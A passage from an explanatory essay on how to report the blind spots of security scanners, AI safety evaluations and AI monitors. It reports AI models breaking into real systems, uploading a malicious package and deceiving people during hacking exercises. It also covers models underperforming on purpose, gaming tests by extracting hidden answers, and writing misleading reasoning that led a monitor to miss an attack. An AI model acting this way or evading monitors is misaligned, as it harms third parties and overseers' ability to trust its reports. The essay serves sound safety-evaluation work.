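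*Guiding Dynamic Symbolic Execution toward Unverified Program Executions* (2016), by the same researchers, gives a small example. A banking program adds a deposit of up to 50,000 to an account and then checks that the balance has not gone down. The balance is a 32-bit whole number, which can't exceed 2,147,483,647. If the balance is 2,147,480,000 and the customer deposits 10,000, the sum is too large to store and wraps round to about minus 2.1 billion. Microsoft's analyser Clousot ignores this kind of overflow, so it reports no problem.

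In the modified version, Clousot's result comes with two notes in the code. The note at the addition records the assumption that the sum does not overflow, and the note at the final check records that the check holds if that assumption is true. The researchers' software turns these notes into instructions for Pex, an automatic test generator. Pex then drops any test in which the assumption holds, because Clousot has already covered that case. This leaves only the test that causes the overflow. Without the notes, Pex would explore six routes through this piece of code and every route through two other pieces that this one calls.

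Christakis and colleagues tried this on 101 methods (small units of code) from nine open-source projects and 13 programming tasks. They compared it with running Clousot and Pex without the guidance:

| | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that only repeated what Clousot had verified | 301 | 175 |
| Tests of something Clousot had not fully verified | 336 | 360 |
| Testing time, for 72 methods with equal coverage | 210 seconds | 100 seconds |

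The guided version ran 16.1% fewer tests in total but 7.1% more useful ones, and it cut testing time by 52.4%. Another version cut the total by 19.2% but produced fewer useful tests. The guided version saves time only if developers run Clousot anyway, because Clousot took 1.9 seconds per method on average, or about 137 seconds for 72 methods, which is more than the 110 seconds saved. A test that fails on one method does not always reveal a real bug, because the rest of the program may never supply the input that causes the failure.

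The notes can also help find errors that testing alone misses. In an example from the 2012 paper, a piece of code contains two errors and Clousot finds neither. Pex finds one on its own and both with the notes, because each recorded assumption gives it another case to try.

This works without operators having to read, remember or recognise anything, but someone still has to find out what the tool assumes. Christakis and colleagues compiled their list of Clousot's assumptions from publications, extensive tests and many discussions with its designers, and their software does not capture a few of them. A maker who published a full list would save other people that work.

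### A required field for blind spots

Some security teams write their own alarms and document what each one misses. In 2017 the data-analysis company Palantir published the template its security team uses, the Alerting and Detection Strategy framework. An engineer who proposes a new alarm has to complete every section, including "Blind Spots and Assumptions". An entry might note that the alarm works only while a monitoring program is running on the computer. A colleague who reads this can set up a second alarm for computers whose monitoring program has stopped reporting. Another section describes how to set off the alarm on purpose, so the team can confirm that it still works.

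Most model cards on Hugging Face lacked a limitations section, which is optional there. A required field ensures that the engineer writes something, even if only "none known." It also puts the information in front of people who can act on it, since the same team writes the entry and responds to the alarm. There seem to be no published figures on whether the field has helped anyone catch more attacks.

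Buyers of commercial products can consult tests run by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. Using ATT&CK, its public catalogue of attack techniques, MITRE imitates a known group of attackers and records how each product responds at every step. The published results show which steps a product missed. MITRE does not score or rank the products, but vendors do. After the 2023 round, for example, CrowdStrike advertised 100% protection, 100% visibility and 100% "analytic detection".

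The 100% is the share of steps in one exercise, which imitated a group that MITRE had named in advance, but a buyer could easily read it as the share of all attacks that the product would catch. Claims of "visibility" need particular care because MITRE also records cases in which a product stored raw data about a step without identifying it as suspicious. That data would help an analyst who went looking, but an analyst who waited for an alarm would get none. MITRE makes this distinction in its detailed results, but a buyer who sees only the advertisement will not learn of it.

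### When attackers read the statement too

Publishing a security tool's blind spot may increase the number of attacks that fall within it, because attackers can change what they do in response. A carmaker that discloses that its sensors work badly in fog does not face this risk, because the disclosure has no effect on the weather.

In the 1,000-item example, 15 of the 50 bad items were in locked folders that the scanner could not read. Suppose attackers learn this and move another 20 of the bad items there. The scanner now misses 36.5 bad items instead of 18.5, and the residual risk of a passing result rises from 2.0% to 3.9%. For passing items in locked folders, the risk rises from 15.7% to about 30%. An operator who accepts every passing result now loses 3,650 units instead of 1,850.

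For an operator who has read the statement and checks every locked folder that passes, the total loss falls from 446 units to about 266, because the attackers have moved files into the folders this operator checks. Publication therefore helps operators who act on it and harms those who don't. If no operator knew of the blind spot beforehand, slightly more than half of them would have to start checking locked folders for publication to reduce the average loss. If attackers moved all 50 bad items there, nearly two thirds would have to. The evidence on manuals and model cards gives little reason to expect that many operators to start checking.

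These figures also assume that a check always finds the problem. A security company gave phishing pages that had got past its working detector to researchers, who showed them to 126 people. The participants easily spotted the badly made pages, but other pages fooled almost everyone. If checks found only half of the bad items in locked folders, the average loss after the attackers' move would be about 2,016 units even if every operator had read the statement, compared with 1,850 before publication.

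The harm from publishing depends on how much attackers learn from it. Skilled attackers can often obtain the same products as defenders and study them, while ordinary operators lack the time and expertise to do so. If the attackers in the example had already moved, withholding the statement would protect nobody, and each operator who read it and acted on it would save more than 3,000 units. Publishing also lets buyers compare products and outside researchers correct a maker's account, and it gives makers more reason to fix weaknesses their competitors know about.

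Advocates of openness sometimes cite Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. The principle applies only partly to detectors, because a scanner that can't read locked folders has no equivalent of a good cipher's secret key to protect the files inside them once its workings are public.

The case for restricting disclosure is strongest when few attackers know of the blind spot, operators can't check well for what the tool misses, and the maker could soon fix it. Less skilled attackers, who would not have found the weakness themselves, gain most from a public description. To limit this risk, security researchers commonly report a software flaw to the maker first and publish after a fix or a deadline, often 90 days. A deadline works less well for a blind spot in a tool's basic design, because the maker may have no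 fix by then.

### Details for operators, an outline for the public

A maker can also give operators the details and the public only an outline. The outline might state that the scanner does not examine some folders and that users should treat a folder as unchecked unless the report shows that the scanner read it. Operators would also receive the exact file types, size limits and settings involved, with an estimate of how many problems the scanner misses because of them. The public outline has to keep the instruction to treat these folders as unchecked, or people who use the tool without a support contract will have only a general warning.

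This arrangement suits a tool with a few dozen trained operators better than one with a million customers, some of whom will pass the details on or may be attackers. It also makes it easy for a maker to hide an embarrassing weakness and give security as the reason. An independent tester with access to the full list could check whether the public outline is fair. Makers of AI monitors face the same choice.

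When a scanner can recognise its blind spot, flagging the individual result also reveals less to attackers than publishing a list of everything it skips. Only attackers who have the scanner would see the flag, and they could probably have found the gap anyway.

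## AI safety evaluations and monitors whose passing results are easy to misread

In an AI safety evaluation, testers give a model a set of tasks, usually along with software that lets it run commands and use other tools, and then grade what it does. The result is a score or rate, such as how often the model completed a simulated cyberattack, which the testers may compare with a threshold. A monitor checks some of what a model writes and does while in use, and flags anything that looks dangerous. Live monitors can block an action before it takes effect, while offline monitors review the record afterwards. Many monitors are themselves AI models that follow written instructions.

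A passing evaluation means only that the model stayed below the threshold on the tasks tested, with the tools and number of attempts allowed. If a monitor raises no flag, nothing it checked met its criteria. A manager deciding on a release could easily take the passing evaluation to mean that the model lacks a dangerous ability, or the absence of flags to mean that it has behaved safely.

### Tests that draw out too little ability

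A model can fail a test of a dangerous ability because the software around it is faulty or because the testers gave it too few attempts. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests models from the leading AI companies, tries to rule this out. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff first try each model on a small set of practice tasks, where they choose suitable software and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run the model six times on each task in the main test and check whether it could write enough text to finish.

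Six attempts can miss an ability that a persistent user would find. A model that succeeds at an attack once in ten tries on average will fail all six attempts 53% of the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53), but a user who lets it try 50 times has a 99.5% chance of at least one success. METR combines results from more than a hundred tasks, so bad luck on one of them hardly affects its overall estimate. The number of attempts matters much more when a developer reports that a model failed a single dangerous task.

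A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how METR looked for this in OpenAI's GPT-5. An AI system reviewed the model's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that strategic underperformance was unlikely. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" also made METR more confident that the measured abilities were not misleading. These checks strengthen the result, but they assume that the model's reasoning reflects what it is doing and that OpenAI's answers were accurate and complete. A reader can't see these assumptions in the score. METR expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

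### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves well only when a situation looks like a test can pass a safety evaluation and still cause harm in use. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users' work, and thought the report mostly presented its evidence clearly. According to a machine-written summary by PulseAugur, METR judged the risk low but was concerned that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the assessment, and that some bad behaviour might have gone undetected.

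Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking exercises. Anthropic simulated the main features of these cases and counted how often each model did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person. Over 150 runs, Claude Mythos 5 did so in 82%, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

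In every harmful run of the simulation, the model had correctly written in its reasoning that the situation was fake in some way. Anthropic therefore wrote in the introduction to its assessment that it was "cautious about how far these results generalize to the real world".

The newer models may have noticed something artificial, such as messages from supposed humans that read as if an AI had written them. If so, they might behave better on a real network, and the 31% and 33% rates would be too high. But a model may also call its surroundings simulated whenever the task would otherwise be impossible. It could then make the same claim on a real network, as Mythos 5 apparently did in the original incident. The simulation can't show which explanation is right. The rates are also hard to translate into a risk for ordinary users, because the software running the test tried to provoke bad behaviour.

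### Reasoning that misleads a monitor

Some monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. They work only as long as the reasoning reflects what the model does. If a developer penalises a model during training whenever its reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, the model may learn to take fewer shortcuts, but it may also learn to take them without mentioning them.

In a hypothetical example, the model takes 1,000 shortcuts before the penalty, of which 900 appear in its reasoning and 100 do not. Afterwards, it takes 560 for the same amount of work, of which 360 appear and 200 do not. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would see a 60% fall in shortcuts, although the total fell by only 44% and the number of hidden shortcuts doubled.

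Anthropic found a related problem when it tested whether its monitors would have caught three of the four hacking incidents. Its offline monitor uses Claude Opus 4.8 to read session records, and a second filter checks what the model flags. Its coding product, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" with a separate classifier that can block dangerous actions as they happen.

| Model in the incident | Actions that the auto-mode classifier would have blocked | Result from the offline monitor |
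|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions and would probably have missed the incident |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| An unreleased research model | 7% | Would have caught the incident, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm it had caused |

Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its environment was a simulation, and the offline monitor treated the attack as permitted. The monitor flagged about half of the actions when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, commands and results. An operator who saw no alarm could not have known whether the session was harmless or the monitor had relied on a false description of it.

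Removing the reasoning from every record would not solve the problem, because the monitor relied largely on the research model's written reasoning to catch it. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would reveal cases where the two results differ, but it would cost roughly twice as much and probably produce more false alarms.

Anthropic's newest live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. But Anthropic had recently built them to detect models escaping from test environments, so their success is weaker evidence that they would catch an unfamiliar kind of failure.

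### Test environments that differ from their description

All four incidents happened in exercises that an outside company had built for Anthropic. The model had to break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site where most Python programmers get their packages, and fifteen real systems installed it.

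The model could use the open internet in these runs, although someone reading the score would naturally assume that it used only the machines provided. A success therefore might not have measured the skill that the exercise was meant to test. The testers had also switched off the usual safeguards against hacking, a standard practice in such exercises that depends on the environment being closed.

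Anthropic's search for affected runs also produced a misleading all-clear. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, which involved six runs. A random check of 1,000 transcripts would have had a 96% chance of finding none of them. But the search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, and Anthropic found a fourth incident there in August while collecting records for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This review found no further cases of similar severity.

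Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it attributed the attacks mainly to operational failures and to Claude's belief that the targets were part of the exercise. By September, it had tested the role of that belief by editing the transcripts. Stronger evidence that the environment was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements.

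None of Anthropic's pre-release tests had pointed to misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted limits. Anthropic has since added such exercises and expects that other gaps remain. It could hardly have published this gap before the incidents, because it did not know about it. Even an honest and complete list of known failure modes leaves some risks undescribed.

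Testers can check whether an evaluation can detect the behaviour it is designed to find. Anthropic simulated an attack based on an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. None of eight Claude production models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained in a way that encouraged cheating did so in 38% of runs. This makes the production models' results more informative, because it shows that the test can detect the attack.

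### What a four-hour time horizon means

People have misread METR's best-known measurement, the 50% time horizon, so often that METR staff have had to correct them publicly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, which expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a human expert needs. METR's tasks mainly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

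METR times skilled people on its tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates task length to the chance of success. One way to write the curve is

chance of success = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*H*)^*b*]

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *H* is the time horizon, and *b* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the chance of success is 50%.

Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and *b* is 0.6. Its chance of success reaches 80% only on tasks that take a person about 24 minutes or less, but it is still 37% on ten-hour tasks and 20% on 40-hour tasks. Someone who reads four hours as the model's upper limit would wrongly conclude that it can't carry out a ten-hour cyberattack, while reading it as the length of task the model completes reliably would lead them to trust the model with far too much.

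The 50% success rate that defines a model's time horizon is an average, and the model's success rate on individual tasks near the horizon can be much higher or lower. METR's chart page gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Operators deciding when to rely on the model would learn more from a description of the tasks it always failed than from the average.

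### How METR's caveats fared with readers

In January, METR (2026) published a list of corrections by one of the paper's main authors, who wrote that many people overstate the precision of the figures and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't support. Some later press accounts still conflict with it. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, says the chart tracks tasks that AI can complete "reliably". Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) describes a doubling of task length as AI getting "twice as good". Marcus had complained earlier, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, that social media posts ignored the measure's restriction to software tasks.

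| What the measure means | Where METR explained it | A conflicting account |
|---|---|---|
| The model succeeds half the time | Abstract of the 2025 paper; text above the online chart | The Star: AI completes the tasks "reliably" |
| The hours are the time a person needs | Abstract; questions and answers below the chart | The Star: the aim was to learn how long agents "could work before getting stuck" |
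| Doubling the horizon does not double how much work AI can automate | January 2026 corrections | Coast FM: AI is getting "twice as good" about every seven months |
| The tasks mainly involve software | Text above the chart; questions and answers below it | Posts seen by Marcus: the trend applies to AI in general |

The Star's article uses the word "reliably", but elsewhere it explains that the hours are human hours, that the tasks are limited to programming and AI research, and that people misunderstand the chart. Coast FM also mentions that the chart concerns software development.

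METR put the 50% success rate in the paper's abstract and in the name of the measure, but people repeat only the number of hours. "A four-hour horizon" includes neither the success rate nor the kind of task. Stating a limit prominently therefore does not guarantee that people will include it when they repeat the result.

The hours also sound more exact than they are. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated a horizon of four hours and 49 minutes, but the 95% confidence interval ran from one hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. In March, METR (2026) discussed a correction that had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which is small compared with that interval. Since May, the chart has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. People see this notice when they look at the chart, which makes it more like a flag on an individual result than a caveat in the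 paper would be.

Other limits took more work to discover. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks had estimated lengths between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models of 2025 fell. Kwa and colleagues had published the information needed to count these tasks, but readers had to count them themselves. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* credits METR with being open about its unrealistic tasks but argues that it was less open about timing a small, biased sample of people. If that is right, some of the misplaced confidence came from gaps in the disclosure rather than careless reading.

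Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those taking two minutes. A rise in the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller advance than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Fithian recommends reading the horizons together with plots that show how well the measure is working.

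METR's test tasks are also tidier than most real work, since they have clear instructions and software can grade them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons on METR's measure with figures from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The comparison shows how far wrong a reader could go by applying the trend to ordinary research work, but it does not show that METR measured its tasks wrongly, because the horizons were extrapolated from another index rather than measured by METR.

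METR updated its time horizon measure in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state a limitation in the title of their report: the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming more difficult to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one of these, AI models designed new evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

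Nobody seems to have measured how any of these caveats affects readers. The press accounts show that some misreadings persisted, but not how common they are or how many the caveats have corrected. Marcus's remark about social media posts is only an informal observation. Researchers could show people the same chart with different captions and ask whether a model with a four-hour horizon might complete a ten-hour attack. That question would test the inference that matters for safety, while asking people to define the horizon would test only whether they had read the caption.

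### What evaluators may publish and developers may remove

An outside evaluator can correct a developer's account only if it is allowed to publish what it finds. Usually, the developer gives the evaluator confidential material and can remove some of it from the public report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR explained that the companies could decide which non-public evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control. At the start of the report, METR states that, except where noted, no other redacted information was important to its conclusions.

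Evaluators have used this freedom to disagree. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that a section of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. For its earlier review of the sabotage report, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and assessed Anthropic's redactions.

Redactions had a much larger effect on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. METR had the right to disclose this, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The opening statement therefore serves as a limitation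 statement for the report, because readers learn from it that they can't check much of the reasoning.

A redacted report can also sound more certain than the full version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures. A reader of the public version could reasonably have assumed the factor was much further below two.

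In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A reader who knew only that the risk was low would not have known that the models were close to that threshold or possibly past it.

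Anthropic said the redactions protect information that could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern if faster progress is itself dangerous. A committee of the UK Parliament asked for the full acceleration assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined on 4 December and acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that commercial sensitivity does not rule out sharing the report in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

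## How to report a passing AI safety result and its blind spots

A manager deciding on a release needs to know what a passing result rules out and what could still go wrong. Several groups have proposed rules for safety reports that would help.

### What existing proposals require

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed checklist, with 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. For each test, the developer should give the scores that would rule the dangerous ability in or out and say whether it chose them before running the test. It should also describe how testers tried to draw out the model's full ability, how uncertain the score is, and what results would have changed the conclusion. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, an independent body can examine and vouch for it.

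In one of their invented examples, a developer announces in advance that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill. The test is easier than real laboratory work, and science undergraduates score 60% on it, so a model that does worse is unlikely to be much help in a laboratory. A higher score would show only that the model needs more testing, not that it is dangerous.

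This reasoning requires a test that is easier than the harmful task but still too hard for the model, and such tests run out as models improve. In June, METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities without more hard tasks.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports missed the same seven of STREAM's 23 criteria entirely. For example, no developer stated what would have falsified its conclusions or fully described how it drew out the model's abilities. The reports came out before STREAM. They were among the most detailed of their time, so other developers probably left out more.

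Details of the method can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one answer. The test's designers later ran their harder version, in which the model has to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could easily have thought that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

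STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting. A developer could satisfy it with a badly designed test, as long as the report gave readers enough information to notice the flaws.

A safety case is more ambitious, because it has to show that a system is safe enough. The method began in the UK nuclear industry in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a definition under which the argument must show that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". If the application or environment changes, the argument may no longer hold, so engineers keep revising the safety case until they retire the system.

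*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. The developer describes how attackers might use the model, chooses test tasks that stand in for those attacks, specifies the test conditions, and explains how the results support the claim. A reader can then look for the weakest step in the argument, such as a test task that barely resembles a real attack.

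An argument that a model is safe because it is incapable of causing harm is hard to defend if the model might underperform on purpose. In that case, according to a worked example in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), "every statement about the system capability carries an unmeasurable error". The example therefore relies on safeguards that work however capable the model is. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) also separates what a model is unable to do from what its environment prevents it from doing, such as connecting to the internet. Testers can check directly whether internet access is blocked, and in Anthropic's hacking exercises it was not.

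In the European Union, developers of the most powerful models can follow the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter requires them to send the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the model's risks are acceptable, with a safety margin in case the tests underestimated its abilities. They must also describe the limits of their safeguards and list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. They must update the report if one of those conditions occurs and, for their most capable models, generally every six months as well.

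The public may see only a summary. Developers can remove commercially sensitive material from it, and they do not have to include those conditions. A company that builds a product on the model might therefore never learn that the safety argument has lapsed.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, published guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026, titled *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network asks evaluators to decide in advance what they are measuring, acknowledge what they leave out and report their uncertainty. It also asks them to report any sign in the output that the model recognised the test, although a model may recognise a test without showing it. The guidance does not cover how to interpret results, so it does not help evaluators explain to a manager what a pass means.

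### Five items for the person who decides

These proposals mostly serve experts who want to review a developer's work. A manager or analyst who has to act on a passing result could use a much shorter report with five items:

1. the claim that the result supports, and similar claims that it does not support
2. what the test covered and what it left out
3. how many planted problems the tool missed, for each class of problem
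4. when the result lapses
5. what the reader should check next

METR's September summary on Claude Opus 5.5 is a good example of how to state claims. METR (2026) named the two questions it was trying to answer, both about whether AI had dramatically sped up research at Anthropic. It also said it had not assessed the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, or checked whether it complied with the thresholds in Anthropic's policies.

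The report should also claim no more than the testers observed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that the worst behaviour found in an assessment is usually only a lower bound on the harm a model could do. "Our testers did not get the model to complete an attack" is therefore safer than "the model cannot complete an attack". The evidence that such wording helps is mixed. Explaining the limits of COVID-19 tests removed some misplaced certainty about them, but similar explanations did not narrow the expectation gap in auditing.

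Under coverage, the report should identify the model version, the tools it had and the safeguards that were switched on. OpenAI (2026) points out that testers sometimes lower a model's safeguards to measure its underlying ability, so the results do not show how the public version behaves. Testers should also explain how they treated cheating. In June, METR (2026) found that its time-horizon measurement for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on this choice, because the model often exploited flaws in the test. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

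The experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong gives some support for describing what a tool leaves out, provided that operators can recognise those cases.

Testers measure misses by planting known problems and counting how many the tool fails to flag. They should report the miss rate for each class of problem separately because a single average can hide a blind spot. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes a similar objection to combining different kinds of evidence into one safety score. The choice of figure mattered in the drone experiment but made little difference in Li and colleagues' COVID-19 trial. The case for separating the classes is arithmetical, since nobody seems to have tested how readers respond to a table of miss rates.

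The expiry conditions are based only on judgement. They seem necessary because a new tool or software update can make an old result irrelevant, but there is no evidence on whether readers would notice that a result had lapsed. Evaluators can at least date their findings. In its November summary on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) said its observations dated from 23 September and referred readers to a later assessment based on much more internal information.

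The best evidence for telling readers what to check next comes from home COVID-19 tests, where a sheet by Woloshin and colleagues did better than the official instructions. Applying this to software releases is an extrapolation. The report also has to name a check that the reader can carry out and that would find the problem, which is harder for an AI agent than for a person with COVID-19 symptoms.

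### One monitor result, written twice

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to write and change its software, and a monitor reviews each working session. At the end of November, the release manager receives this message:

> PASSED. No harmful actions found in 12,000 sessions.

With the five items, the same result might look like this:

| Item | Report for November |
|---|---|
| Result | No harmful actions found within single sessions. The monitor rarely detects harm spread over several sessions. |
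| Supports | The agent probably did not send passwords or keys outside the company in any one session. |
| Does not support | "The agent is safe", or "the agent made no harmful changes". |
| Covered | Commands and their results in 12,000 sessions. Staff reviewed all 31 flags and judged them harmless. |
| Left out | 900 sessions on contractors' computers. |
| Planted problems missed | Passwords or keys sent out: 0 of 300 (true rate up to 1%). Security checks switched off: 12 of 100 (up to 19%). Harm spread over sessions: 36 of 40. |
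| Lapses | On 31 December, or earlier if the agent or monitor changes or the agent gets new tools. |
| Check next | Before release, read all of November's changes to the login and payment code together, not session by session. |

The manager can use the results on the planted problems to judge how strong a sign of safety the lack of genuine flags is. If the agent had sent out a password, the monitor would almost certainly have flagged it. But the monitor catches only about one in ten harmful changes that the agent spreads over several sessions. Assuming it catches or misses each one independently, it would have had about a 35% chance of missing all of them if there had been ten in November (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Even with 28, the chance would have been about 5%.

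The last item deals with this gap. Reading every change made in November would take too long, but a programmer can easily find the changes to the login and payment code, where hidden harm would be most serious. This check would miss harm elsewhere in the software, so the manager still has to accept some risk or pay for a wider review.

### What a run without failures can prove

The "up to 1%" in the example is the 95% upper limit on the share of problems the monitor misses. If a monitor misses a share *p* of problems, the chance that it catches all of *n* independent ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. When *n* is large, the limit is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 planted problems and no misses, it is about 3/300, or 1%. A monitor that missed 1% of problems would still catch all 300 about one time in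 twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049).

The same formula applies when a model completes *n* test tasks without doing anything harmful. After 300 clean trials, the model could still cause harm in 1% of sessions, or 500 out of 50,000. Testers would need about 30,000 clean trials to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000.

Repeating a task adds little information if the model nearly always does the same thing each time. If the 300 trials are 30 such tasks attempted ten times each, the testers learn little more than they would from 30 trials, so the upper limit on the failure rate is closer to 10%.

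The limit also holds only for situations like those in the test. If 10% of real sessions are much longer than any test session, 300 clean trials put a 1% limit on the failure rate in the other 90% but no limit on the rate in the long sessions. The overall failure rate could then be as high as 10.9%. It probably isn't, since every long session would have to fail, but the test can't rule it out.

More trials will not solve the problem if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it always behaves well in tests it recognises, and it recognises 270 of the 300 trials. Only the other 30 provide evidence about its behaviour in use, so the limit is again about 10%. If it recognises all 300, the clean record is compatible with any failure rate in use, and another 3,000 trials of the same kind would add nothing. Testers usually can't count the recognised trials, because a model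 may recognise a test without showing it in its output.

For a monitor, the corresponding risk is that real misconduct looks different from the planted kind, especially if the model is trying to hide it. A report that gives the 1% limit should therefore state the assumption behind it, as in "up to 1%, if real leaks resemble the ones we planted". Testers can make that assumption more plausible by basing planted problems on real incidents, as Anthropic did in its simulations.

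### Two monitors with the same blind spot

A company could add a second monitor to catch what the first one misses. If each misses 10% of problems and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of problems will get past both (0.1 × 0.1). This calculation fails if the monitors share a blind spot. For example, the false claim that misled Anthropic's offline monitor in the Mythos 5 incident could have misled any other monitor that relied on the same written reasoning.

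Let *m* be the share of problems that each monitor misses, and *s* the share that lies in a blind spot common to both. If their misses are unrelated outside that blind spot, then

share missed by both = *s* + (*m* − *s*)² / (1 − *s*)

The results for two monitors that each miss 10% are:

| Problems in the shared blind spot | Problems missed by both monitors |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 2.7% |
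| 5% | 5.3% |
| 8% | 8.0% |

If both monitors miss the same 8% of cases, the second catches only a fifth of the first one's misses. A manager who multiplied the two published miss rates would expect it to catch nine tenths of them and would underestimate the remaining misses by a factor of eight.

The manager can't work out the overlap from the separate miss rates. Two monitors that each miss 10% of problems could both miss anywhere from none to 10% of them, depending on how many of the same problems they miss. The developer should therefore run both monitors on the same planted problems and report how many got past both, again by class.

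Monitors that use the same underlying model or read the same records are more likely to share blind spots. Pairing a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning with one that sees only its commands and their results may work better, since Anthropic's offline monitor did worse with the reasoning in one incident and probably needed it in another. People can share blind spots too. If a manager skips the recommended check because a colleague has "already looked at it", but the colleague only read the monitor's report, both approvals depend on that report.

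### Unread caveats, selective disclosure and lost users

People may not read a longer report. Most users in Carcello's survey skipped the standard audit report, and journalists left out METR's 50% success rate. The sample report therefore puts the main blind spot in the result line, the line people are most likely to read and repeat. The technical detail that STREAM requires can go in a separate document for reviewers. This arrangement is a reasonable guess but needs testing, because readers might still reduce the whole report to "passed".

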